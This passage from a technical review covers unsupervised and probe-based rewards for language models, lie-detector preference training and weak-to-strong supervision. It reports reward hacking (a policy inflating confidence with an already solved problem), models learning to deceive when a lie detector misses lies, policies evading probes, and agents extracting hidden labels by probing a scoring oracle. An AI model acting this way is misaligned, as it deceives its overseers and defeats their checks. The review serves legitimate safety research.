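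Without the entropy term, the best policy always gives the single most probable response, which is the limit of sharpening. Li and colleagues note that repeating the procedure would then bring no further improvement. This is true once one response has all the probability, but with a KL penalty each round would continue to sharpen the model, as in the example above.

### The experiment with the endogenous reward

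Li and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems, with a frozen copy of the same model supplying the reward.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.0 | 20.4 |
| AMC | 42.3 | 49.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 67.4 |
| Minerva | 12.1 | 22.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.4 | 34.2 |
| Average | 33.0 | 38.8 |

Scores rose on all five benchmarks, but the reward differed from the one in the theorem. Li and colleagues again discounted later tokens, by 5% at each step, so in a solution of several hundred tokens the final answer would hardly affect the reward. This is an odd choice given that Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* that accuracy correlated most strongly with confidence in the last few tokens and little with confidence in the early ones.

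The reward may have worked mainly by changing how solutions began. In Li and colleagues' example, the untrained model started a solution, switched to Python code and made up the code's output. The trained model solved the same problem clearly. A model that learns to avoid such detours could score higher without reasoning better.

The gain of 5.8 points is also modest for this model. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports an increase from 33.7% to 51.6% on maths benchmarks for the same base model, using agreement in meaning as the reward. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks and prompts may differ. Li and colleagues compared their trained model only with the untrained one, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from this reward.

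### Some Qwen models improve with random rewards

Prabhudesai and colleagues found that training with a random reward helped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even though such a reward favours no response on average, so the model should learn nothing from it. They trained the model separately for each of five benchmarks. On all but GSM8K, they trained and tested it on the same questions, without using the correct answers in training.

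| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.2% |
| Random 0 or 1 | 52.8% |
| Correct answer format only | 52.8% |
| Self-certainty | 55.5% |
| Most common answer | 55.9% |
| Low entropy | 57.7% |

Random rewards produced about a third of the improvement that rewarding low entropy did, and the same average as rewarding the answer format alone. Gains for Qwen models, including the result for the endogenous reward, are therefore hard to interpret without such a control. The lead of rewarding low entropy over rewarding the most common answer came entirely from AIME, a set of 30 problems.

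Random rewards do not help every Qwen model. When Zhao and colleagues used them to train the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, its performance fell sharply. The results may differ because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could already follow instructions, but the two experiments also used different data and settings.

Rewarding a model for being less confident can also improve its performance. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses a result in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved by 27.4% on MATH500 when trained with a term that increased entropy and no reward for correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues report that this kind of training eventually collapsed. If both raising and lowering a model's confidence can improve its score, at least some of the gain must have another cause.

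Qwen may have seen the benchmark problems in pretraining, in which case almost any further training could help it recall the answers. This can't explain every result. OLMo 2's training data are public, and its accuracy on MATH rose from 30.2% to 37.2% when it was trained on self-certainty, compared with 37.4% when it was trained on correct answers. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* describes pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on data with benchmark material removed. The model still improved substantially after about ten training steps on a single unlabelled problem. Such brief training is much more likely to draw out an existing ability than to teach a new one.

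### When do the gains stop?

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of rewards based on confidence and agreement. Performance consistently rose and then fell. The timing depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched correctness, and less on engineering choices.

Each measure can fail in its own way, as Zhao and colleagues found:

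| Reward | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | Qwen2.5-3B | Responses quickly became very short and accuracy fell |
| Average log-probability | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Responses became too long and training became unstable |
| Low entropy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | The model wrote the same character whatever the prompt |
| Self-certainty from a frozen model | Qwen2.5-3B | The model added an already solved problem to its answers |

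The last failure is a clear case of reward hacking. After about 100 updates, the policy had learned to raise its average confidence with an easy, solved problem, and accuracy on the real problems collapsed. Training was stable when Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty from the current policy instead. But their main run with this model lasted only 58 steps, too short to rule out the later decline that He and colleagues observed. Larger models also needed different settings. With the original settings, Qwen2.5-7B solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one, a behavior that worsened as training continued.

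Majority voting can collapse because it rewards popular mistakes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong answer that wins the first vote earns the reward, becomes more common and wins later votes by larger margins. Collecting more votes does not help. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors due to chance in a small sample from errors due to the model usually being wrong. The table shows how often the majority is right when a question has two possible answers.

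| Model's accuracy on the question | 15 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79% | 98% |
| 40% | 21% | 2% |

Taking more votes makes the reward more reliable if the model's most likely answer is right, but more consistently wrong if it isn't. Without outside information, developers generally can't tell which is true, because a wrong majority can be just as large as a right one. Wang and colleagues therefore address only the errors due to chance, by making more cautious updates when the vote is divided. Their method matched or beat the best existing one in 24 of 30 tests. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) instead accepts an answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and uses the votes to identify answers that are probably wrong.

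He and colleagues found that training on a small set of problems avoided collapse and could improve reasoning even when the majority answers were wrong. This is useful for adapting a model to a particular set of questions, but it does not provide a way to keep improving the model with more data. For that, they consider rewards that don't depend on the model's confidence more promising, especially on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. In their early experiments with such checks, performance kept improving without the usual collapse.

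## Can features inside the network serve as the reward?

Rewards based on confidence or agreement fail when a model is consistently wrong. Even then, a probe can sometimes find the right answer in the model's activations, so researchers have tried using its output as the reward. This works well for choosing among finished answers. Training a policy on a probe's score is riskier, because the policy may raise the score without getting better. Most of these rewards also need labels, so they make the reward model much smaller but don't remove it.

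### From an activation to a score

An ordinary reward model already works much like a probe. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, write its final linear layer as:

r(x, y) = h · w

Here h is the network's representation of the response, and w is a list of weights. Training a reward model usually adjusts both w and the network that produces h. To get a reward from a probe, developers leave the network unchanged and fit only w, which takes much less computation.

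Researchers first have to choose a layer. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a probe on each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, and kept the most accurate one, which was on layer 20. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in a response, while other researchers use only the last token. Suppose the average activation has just two numbers, 3 and 1 for response A and 1 and 2 for response B, and the probe's weights are 1 and −0.5. Response A scores 2.5 and response B scores 0.

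The simplest use of such a score is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) applies this to reasoning problems and finds that activations represent a solution's correctness linearly. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) uses a probe for sycophancy to correct an ordinary reward model, and finds that picking answers by the combined score reduces sycophancy.

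### A reward model built from sparse features

A sparse autoencoder separates the features that are mixed together in an activation. Its encoder turns an activation z into a much longer list f, in which most of the numbers are zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from f:

f = max(0, W × z + b)

ẑ = f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + … + c

W, b and c are learned values, and each d is a direction that stands for one feature. Training minimises the squared difference between z and ẑ, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of f. The penalty keeps most features inactive for any one text, which makes it easier to work out what each feature represents.

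In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use published sparse autoencoders to build a small reward model. They run preferred and rejected responses through a frozen language model and count how often each feature is active in each group. A feature that is active in 70% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones, for example, gets a separation score of 0.5. They keep the 128 features most skewed towards preferred responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. For a new response, they measure how far its activation points along each of these 256 features' directions, and a small network turns the measurements into a score.

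This network has about 130,000 trainable parameters, compared with 39 million to 108 million for the other reward models in the study. Liu and colleagues trained all of them on about 1,000 labelled examples for each task. The table shows how often versions of the small network, each given different information taken from Gemma-2-9B-it, preferred the right response.

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
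|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 chosen directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| The whole activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions did nearly as well as the chosen ones, and the whole activation did slightly better, so most of the accuracy comes from the language model's representation rather than the choice of sparse features. Gemma-2-9B-it is also post-trained, so its earlier preference training may have helped shape that representation.

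The sparse features had a small advantage in training. Liu and colleagues had the policy write pairs of responses, used the reward model to discard pairs that seemed to be the wrong way round, and trained the policy on the rest with DPO. On SafeRLHF, the policy's accuracy was 78.1% with no filtering, 78.7% with a filter that used the whole activation, and 79.9% with SparseRM. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the sparse directions changing less between the training data and the policy's own responses. They picked the best of five rounds of training in each case, so the gap of about one point could partly reflect that choice.

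Other researchers use sparse features mainly to explain a reward. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) puts an autoencoder inside a reward model that still trains on an ordinary preference dataset, so that people can trace a score to a few features.

### Scoring reasoning before it becomes text

Huginn-3.5B, an experimental language model, does much of its reasoning without writing anything. It passes its activations through the same block of layers 32 times by default, then converts the result into text. People can't read these intermediate steps, but Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, trained a small classifier that could often predict from them whether the answer would be correct. To train it, they sampled five answers to each training problem and labelled each one right or wrong. The classifier separated correct from incorrect reasoning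 almost perfectly on SVAMP, a set of school maths problems (AUROC close to 1), and less well on the programming problems in MBPP (AUROC around 0.8).

Latent Thinking Optimization uses the classifier's score, r, to choose among several samples without changing the model's weights. It picks a sample at random and accepts it with probability

e^((r − r_max)/β)

where r_max is the highest score in the set. With β at 0.1, a sample scoring 0.9 is always accepted if that is the highest score, and one scoring 0.7 has a 14% chance. Du and colleagues prove that the accepted samples follow the same formula as the best policy in RLHF, π_ref × e^(r/β), restricted to the samples drawn. As β approaches zero, the method turns into best-of-N sampling, which depends more heavily on the classifier being right.

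The method also works on ordinary language models if the classifier reads activations from several layers. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | One answer | Majority vote | Latent Thinking Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-3.5B | 32.6% | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.3% | 27.5% | 38.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.8% | 52.9% | 56.5% |

Majority voting is the fairer comparison, since it also draws many samples. The gain over majority voting ranges from 3.6 points for Mistral to 11.4 for Llama. A classifier trained only on common-sense questions improved Huginn's results on maths, so it seems to have learned something more general than what a correct answer looks like in one subject.

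### Training against hallucination

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire go further and use probes as the reward in reinforcement learning. They wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims in long answers. Checking an answer is expensive because it contains about 63 claims, and a judge may need to search the web for each one.

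Prasad and colleagues first use two probes to find factual claims and estimate which are false. When a claim looks false, the policy must keep, retract or correct it, and write a suitable response. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. The reward is this score multiplied by the original Gemma model's ratings for legibility and relevance, so it also relies partly on a prompted judge.

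After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of this reduction did not come from the policy learning to make fewer false claims in the first place:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The policy's first attempt contained fewer false claims | 10 |
| Seeing corrections in the text made later claims more accurate | 35 |
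| Corrections and retractions resolved false claims | 13 |

The full system also generated 32 possible responses to each suspect claim and used the probes to choose one. Applying the same monitoring to the original model and inserting its corrections into the text, without reinforcement learning, gave a reduction of roughly 31%. The trained policy made as many claims per answer as the original model, so it did not simply become more cautious.

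Computing the probes' rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini 2.5 Pro check every response with web search. When choosing among 256 responses per claim, the probes also succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma did when asked to score its own corrections from 1 to 10. Prasad and colleagues take this as evidence that Gemma represents the quality of a correction better than it can state it. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, while Gemma had only a prompt, so the training may explain some of the gap. Gemini also graded the final results, so any mistakes it made consistently would count as successes.

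### The remaining supervision

Each of these systems still uses a trained judge, although a very small one. SparseRM's judge learned from preference pairs, Latent Thinking Optimization's from known answers, and the one in the work on hallucination from Gemini's fact-checking. This approach can save a lot of money, and a thousand labels are much easier to collect than a million. It helps less with tasks that people can't judge, because a probe trained on mistaken labels may learn the mistakes. Contrast-consistent search avoids labels, but it may find a feature other than truth, and a policy trained on that feature would learn to pursue it.

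### What happens when a policy trains on the score?

A probe's accuracy on a fixed model is weak evidence that its score would make a good training target. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, tested the same probe for selecting solutions and as a training reward. The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The probe distinguished correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.98, and choosing the best of 16 solutions by its score raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the score was used as the reward in reinforcement learning, accuracy fell by 25 points.

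The policy had learned to produce stylistic features that accompanied correct answers in the probe's training data. In a further experiment, pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction affected accuracy no more than pushing them in a random direction. This helps explain what the policy learned, because the probe had found a sign of correctness that did not itself make answers correct. The collapse occurred in a very small model on one kind of puzzle, and Yeung and Ramaswamy did not repeat the reward experiment on their larger model.

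A probe's score can become unreliable in two ways. The policy may write text that misleads the probe, as with any reward model. If the probe reads the policy's own activations, training may also change how the policy represents the concept, so that the probe no longer tracks it. The second problem also matters after training, because developers may want to use the same kind of probe to monitor the finished model.

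### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when a detector makes a model more honest. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicted information in the prompt. They trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. The simulated raters valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1, so under the Bradley-Terry model they preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the resulting preferences, either with DPO or with a reward model and GRPO.

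| Training method | Lies that the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the outcome changed sharply once the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. DPO was less sensitive, and its deception rate stayed below 25% for realistic detectors, probably because DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas GRPO lets the policy try new answers and discover which ones score well. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a stronger KL penalty brought deception close to zero, because the reference model was already fairly honest.

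Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies. In their experiments, however, raising the share of lies caught from about 68% to 91% also raised the share of truthful answers wrongly flagged as lies from 0.1% to 1%. They also found that a more powerful reward model generally led to more deception, presumably because it learned more accurately which lies were rewarded in the labels.

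The experiment used one dataset and simple simulated raters who usually favoured lies they didn't notice. Real raters might prefer the truth more often, which would weaken the pressure to deceive. Larger models might learn to exploit a detector's mistakes from fewer examples.

### Freezing the network and other safeguards

Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent evasion by running their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads the policy's text, so the policy can't raise its reward by changing its own activations. They found no sign that the policy had learned to mislead the probes instead. The probes also worked about as well on the trained policy's activations as on the frozen copy's. They acknowledge that longer training might change this.

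Freezing the network is not enough by itself. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations, and some policies still learned to deceive. An important difference between the two experiments is that the policy in the hallucination work could reliably score well by writing a good correction, while in the deception experiment an undetected lie earned more reward than the truth. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a forum discussion, similarly argues that when a policy has an acceptable alternative to fooling a probe, the probe only has to be harder to fool than the alternative is to learn.

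The discussion also includes a warning against retraining a probe every hundred steps or so while training the policy against it. Retraining might keep the reward accurate for longer, but it could gradually produce a model that no probe can read. Training against one fixed probe may leave other signs of the same concept intact, which would let developers fit a new probe afterwards.

Wehner and Fritz tested this idea on a small scale. They had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each toxic comment, used probes to pick the least and most toxic replies, and trained the model with DPO. For comparison, they repeated this with an ordinary text classifier in place of the probes. They then measured how well held-out probes, which they had fitted before training the model but not used to train it, still detected toxicity. They did the same with new probes fitted after training.

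| Source of the preference labels | Toxic replies | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The untrained model gave toxic replies 23% of the time. Surprisingly, toxicity was easier to detect after training with probes than after training with the text classifier. In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz used supervised fine-tuning with a penalty that directly changed the activations the probe was reading. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but new probes worked about as well as before. Each result comes from a single run tested on 100 comments, so small differences mean little. The type of probe may also matter. Wehner and Fritz cite Gupta and Jenner, who found that policies learned to evade simple linear probes in reinforcement learning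 but had more difficulty with probes that use attention.

### Using a probe without rewarding it

A probe can also help with training without defining the reward. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually subtract a baseline from the reward for each response. The baseline is the policy's average reward on that prompt. If correct solutions earn 1 and incorrect ones earn 0, a policy that solves a problem 75% of the time has a baseline of 0.75, so a correct solution counts as +0.25 and an incorrect one as −0.75. GRPO estimates the baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt, often eight or more.

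*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe to predict the baseline from the policy's activations and its uncertainty about each token. The method needs only two responses per prompt, so the same amount of computing covers more prompts. The reward still comes from a program that checks the answer. With Qwen3-4B, the method averaged 58.1 across 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.8 for DAPO, a strong version of GRPO that used eight responses per prompt.

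A mistaken baseline does not change which answers the policy should be trained to produce. If the probe predicted 50% in the example above, the two solutions would count as +0.5 and −0.5, so the correct one would still score 1 higher. This holds only if a response's baseline does not depend on that response, so Choi and colleagues predict each response's baseline from the other's activations. Without this precaution, the average score in their test on maths problems fell from 50.1 to 40.7. They also retrain the probe throughout, which is less of a concern here because the policy does not benefit when the probe is wrong. Its predictions were about as accurate at the end of training as at the start.

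## Do these methods hold up where people cannot check the answers?

Eliciting what a model knows would be most useful on questions that people can't answer. But researchers can measure accuracy only if they have correct answers, so nearly all the evidence comes from questions that people can check. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to catch AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A method that failed would still label every case, often with high confidence, and researchers would have no correct labels to reveal the failure. Canavan and colleagues warn that the failure might go unnoticed until something went catastrophically wrong.

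Researchers simulate tasks that people cannot check by taking a task with known answers, hiding the labels during training and using them only in the final test. The results carry over to tasks beyond human ability only if the tasks are alike. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy in three respects: no feature of the data is more salient to the model than truth, true and false claims are equally common, and every question has a definite answer.

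### How the stress test worked

Canavan and colleagues built datasets without these advantages and tried a range of methods on them. They used the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1, which had to judge each claim without writing out any reasoning.

| Method | How it scores a claim | Labels used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Log-probability of "True" minus that of "False" | None |
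| Random few-shot prompt | The same, after examples with random labels | None |
| Bootstrapped prompt | The same, after examples the model has labelled over several rounds | None |
| CCS and PCA probes | Position along a direction found from contrast pairs | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Position along a direction learned from comparisons of numbers | Easy task only |
| Golden few-shot prompt, supervised probe | As above, but with correct labels | Test task |

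The last row gives the ceilings, which show how well the model can do when labels are available. The researchers tested probes pointing in random directions as a baseline.

Many of the results are AUROC scores, which measure how often a true claim ranks above a false one (guessing gives 0.5). AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a method can score well even if it calls every claim true.

Canavan and colleagues still used labels to make two choices about the probes trained without them. They read the activations at the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary GSM8K problems, and used AUROC to decide which end of each direction counted as true. A developer with no correct labels couldn't make either choice this way and might get worse results.

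### When something stands out more than truth

In one test, the model was given two solutions to a maths problem and had to identify the correct one. The prompt also included an answer attributed to a professor, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and question marks to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and rewriting it in the past or future tense changed most by less than 2.

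Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did more damage because it is more salient to the model. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' conclusion that unsupervised probes find whatever feature is most prominent. Cluster normalisation, which had helped against such distractions in earlier experiments, made no noticeable difference here.

The next test used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, where accuracy was unrelated to political leaning. Every method's labels matched political leaning better than accuracy when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, and almost every method's labels still did when the prompt asked whether it was factually correct. In a similar test on comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but the labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about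 as well as explicitness, or better.

These mistakes would matter more in a reward than in a benchmark. A policy rewarded for factual accuracy according to such labels could learn to take a political side instead. Developers who suspected this could look for it, since people can recognise political leaning. They would have much more trouble if the salient feature were one that people can't detect.

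### When one answer is much more common

Safety tasks often involve finding a few bad cases among many good ones. This imbalance is a particular problem for CCS and PCA, because subtracting the average activation should remove the truth signal when the claims in the training set are all true or all false.

On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did significantly worse than with a balanced set when all the training solutions were correct, as expected. When all the training solutions were incorrect, they did as well as with a balanced set or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. Perhaps wrong solutions differ in how obviously wrong they are, while correct solutions are more alike. Subtracting the average would then leave some variation in apparent truth for a probe to find.

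The second dataset contained sequences of ten shell commands. GPT-4o mini had written most of them, either while doing its assigned task honestly or while trying to download and run dummy malware. The methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones after training on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. When the training set was 99% or 100% safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87, and the balance of the training set couldn't affect it because it had learned only from comparisons of numbers. The same probe scored 0.67 on the smaller model.

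Even an AUROC of 0.87 may be too low for finding malicious sequences. If 10 of 1,000 sequences are malicious and people review the most suspicious ones first, the average malicious sequence would have about 130 safe ones ahead of it at an AUROC of 0.87, and about 250 at 0.75.

Results were poor even with equal numbers of safe and malicious examples. Summarizing the study in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to salient features such as answer length. The data also contained a shortcut, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones. A detector that used only this difference would have an AUROC of about 0.79, higher than most of the methods achieved.

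### Questions without a correct answer

A useful method should also show when the model is uncertain. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims, such as one about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They rewrote the claims so that none was objectively correct or incorrect. Ideally, the maths solutions would score very high or very low, and the political claims would score in between.

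They measured this with relative confidence. Let G be the scores for maths and P the scores for politics, with averages μ_G and μ_P:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / (½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²)

The table shows three invented sets of scores.

| Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and −4 | 1 and −1 | 94% |
| 4 and −4 | 4 and −4 | 50% |
| 1 and −1 | 7 and 5 | 5% |

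The first method gives confident outputs only for maths, while the second gives equally confident outputs for maths and politics. The third mainly distinguishes maths from politics.

With the 70-billion-parameter model, some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions, but none reached a relative confidence of 60% without labels for the test task. If the average scores are equal, 60% means that the maths scores are only about 1.2 times as spread out as the political ones. CCS mostly separated maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting eventually marked every politically liberal answer as correct. The supervised probe did much better, but it had trained on political claims labelled 0.5, halfway between true and false.

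Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic and that the sharp difference between the subjects caused some of the failures. Political values also differ from factual questions that are too hard for the model, so the test is only indirect evidence of how confident these methods would be on an unsolved scientific problem.

### Ensembles and easy labels

The researchers also tried two possible remedies. The first was to combine many probes, in the hope that at least one tracked truth. Each ensemble used 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or the leading PCA directions. To stop the probes from cancelling each other out, the researchers added them one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the existing ensemble on at least half the examples.

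The second remedy was to add labels from an easy task. One version trained a probe with the CCS loss on the hard examples and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. Another combined probes in an ensemble and gave more weight to those that did well on the easy task. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on that task got about seven times the weight of one with 0.7.

Ensembles of PCA probes were the only exception on the PolitiFact statements, where their labels no longer followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. On the news comments, their labels still did. In the mixture of maths and politics, a PCA ensemble weighted by the easy task was also worse than some other methods at ranking the maths solutions. Neither remedy worked reliably, and a developer without labels could not tell which tasks either had worked on.

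### Does training on easy questions help with hard ones?

The easy-to-hard probe comes from an older approach, in which people label only the questions they can answer and hope that the training carries over to harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested how much of the benefit of hard training data a model could get from easy data. They measured accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, after training on hard data and with no training:

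supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

If accuracy is 50% with no training, 58% with easy data and 60% with hard data, the model has recovered 80% of the gap.

The main experiments gave the base model Llama 2 70B eight or ten examples in the prompt, or used 160 examples to train a probe or fine-tune the model. They measured difficulty by features such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. Easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. It could be the better choice when hard questions were more difficult to label. In a simulation where people mislabelled hard questions twice as often as easy ones, easy data gave better results once 10% of the easy labels were wrong.

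The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On university science and maths questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, while third-grade examples recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues note that they could test only questions that people had already answered reliably, so their results may not extend to questions that nobody can answer.

A more detailed test gave less encouraging results. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of thousands of language models. They used a formula with the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between a model's ability and the question's difficulty. They divided each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, fine-tuned models on one level and tested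 them on the others. Fine-tuning helped mainly at neighbouring levels, and when the gap was large it sometimes made the model worse.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalisation. But their measure of difficulty had little relation to what people find hard, and supervision depends on which examples people can label. They also used models that were already instruction-tuned, so there was probably less ability left for a few easy examples to elicit than in the base model Hase and colleagues used.

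The training method may matter too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easier problems improved results on harder ones with most methods, but not with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used. The benefit was close to zero or negative when the test presented the same kind of procedure in a different form. Tasks that people can't check may differ from the training examples in form as well as difficulty.

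### Can a weak model supervise a stronger one?

Another way to imitate the problem is to let a small model play the part of the human. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a project at OpenAI, trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct labels as a ceiling. Their measure was

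performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

A student that merely copied its supervisor would score 0, and one that matched the ceiling would score 1.

The models were base models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. The large model already had much of the knowledge the tasks required, so it could often learn a task without learning its supervisor's mistakes. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80% when an added loss term rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels.

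The results were much worse on the task this report is about. With the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often peaked and then fell during the first pass through the data, because the student began to copy the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues recovered 30% to 40% by first training the student to predict the text of the responses and then stopping when accuracy peaked. But they needed correct labels to find that peak, and they describe this step as cheating.

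They also explain why a weak model is an imperfect substitute for a person. Language models learn to predict human writing, so a future model may easily imitate human errors, whereas GPT-4 was never trained to imitate small models. GPT-4's pretraining data also probably included human discussion of many of the test questions. Knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to draw out.

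### Weak supervision of preferences since 2025

A student can recover part of this gap and still be worse than it was before training. If the supervisor scores 60%, the untrained strong model 75%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 50% of the gap even though training lowered its score by 5 points. In *Contrastive Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) found such a drop when they trained chat models on a weaker model's responses. The table shows averages over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

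| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Responses from the weak model | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| The same, with a confidence loss | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| Contrastive responses, then DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Jiang and colleagues generated the contrastive responses by comparing the weak model before and after its preference training and favouring tokens whose probability had risen. This steers the text towards a high implicit reward, so they needed no separate reward model. But the weak model still needed preference training, so the method passes on a learned preference instead of finding one already in the strong model.

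*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether weakly supervised reward models work on preference data from a different source, and found that they often do not. One Qwen3-8B student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF appeared to recover 1,537.5% of the gap between its weak teacher and the ceiling on new examples from that dataset, but it was slightly less accurate than the teacher on Anthropic's harmlessness data. The percentage is so large mostly because the gap was very small, since a gain of 1.23 points over a gap of 0.08 would produce it.

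Le and colleagues had some success with a penalty for moving the student's activations away from those of the original model. For a student trained on UltraFeedback, the penalty raised its lead over its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. But a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 still did 2.61 points worse than its teacher on the same test.

A small number of correct labels can also help a lot. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses them to train a network that predicts, from the weak teacher's activations, when the teacher's labels are reliable. A student trained only on the labels predicted to be reliable did as well as one trained on correct labels, and sometimes better, in tests of knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. The method still requires someone who can correctly label a few examples from the same field.

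AI agents achieved the highest published figure for preferences. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for better ways to train Qwen3-4B-Base on labels from a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Two researchers had spent a week tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on chat preferences. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. One of their methods used CCS to decide which weak labels to trust and recovered 93%.

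However, the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and see the score for each submission, which the researchers calculated from the correct labels. Some agents worked out individual labels by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. Nobody could provide such a score for a task without known answers. The best method also worked on maths and code, but another worked only on maths. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on production data with Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

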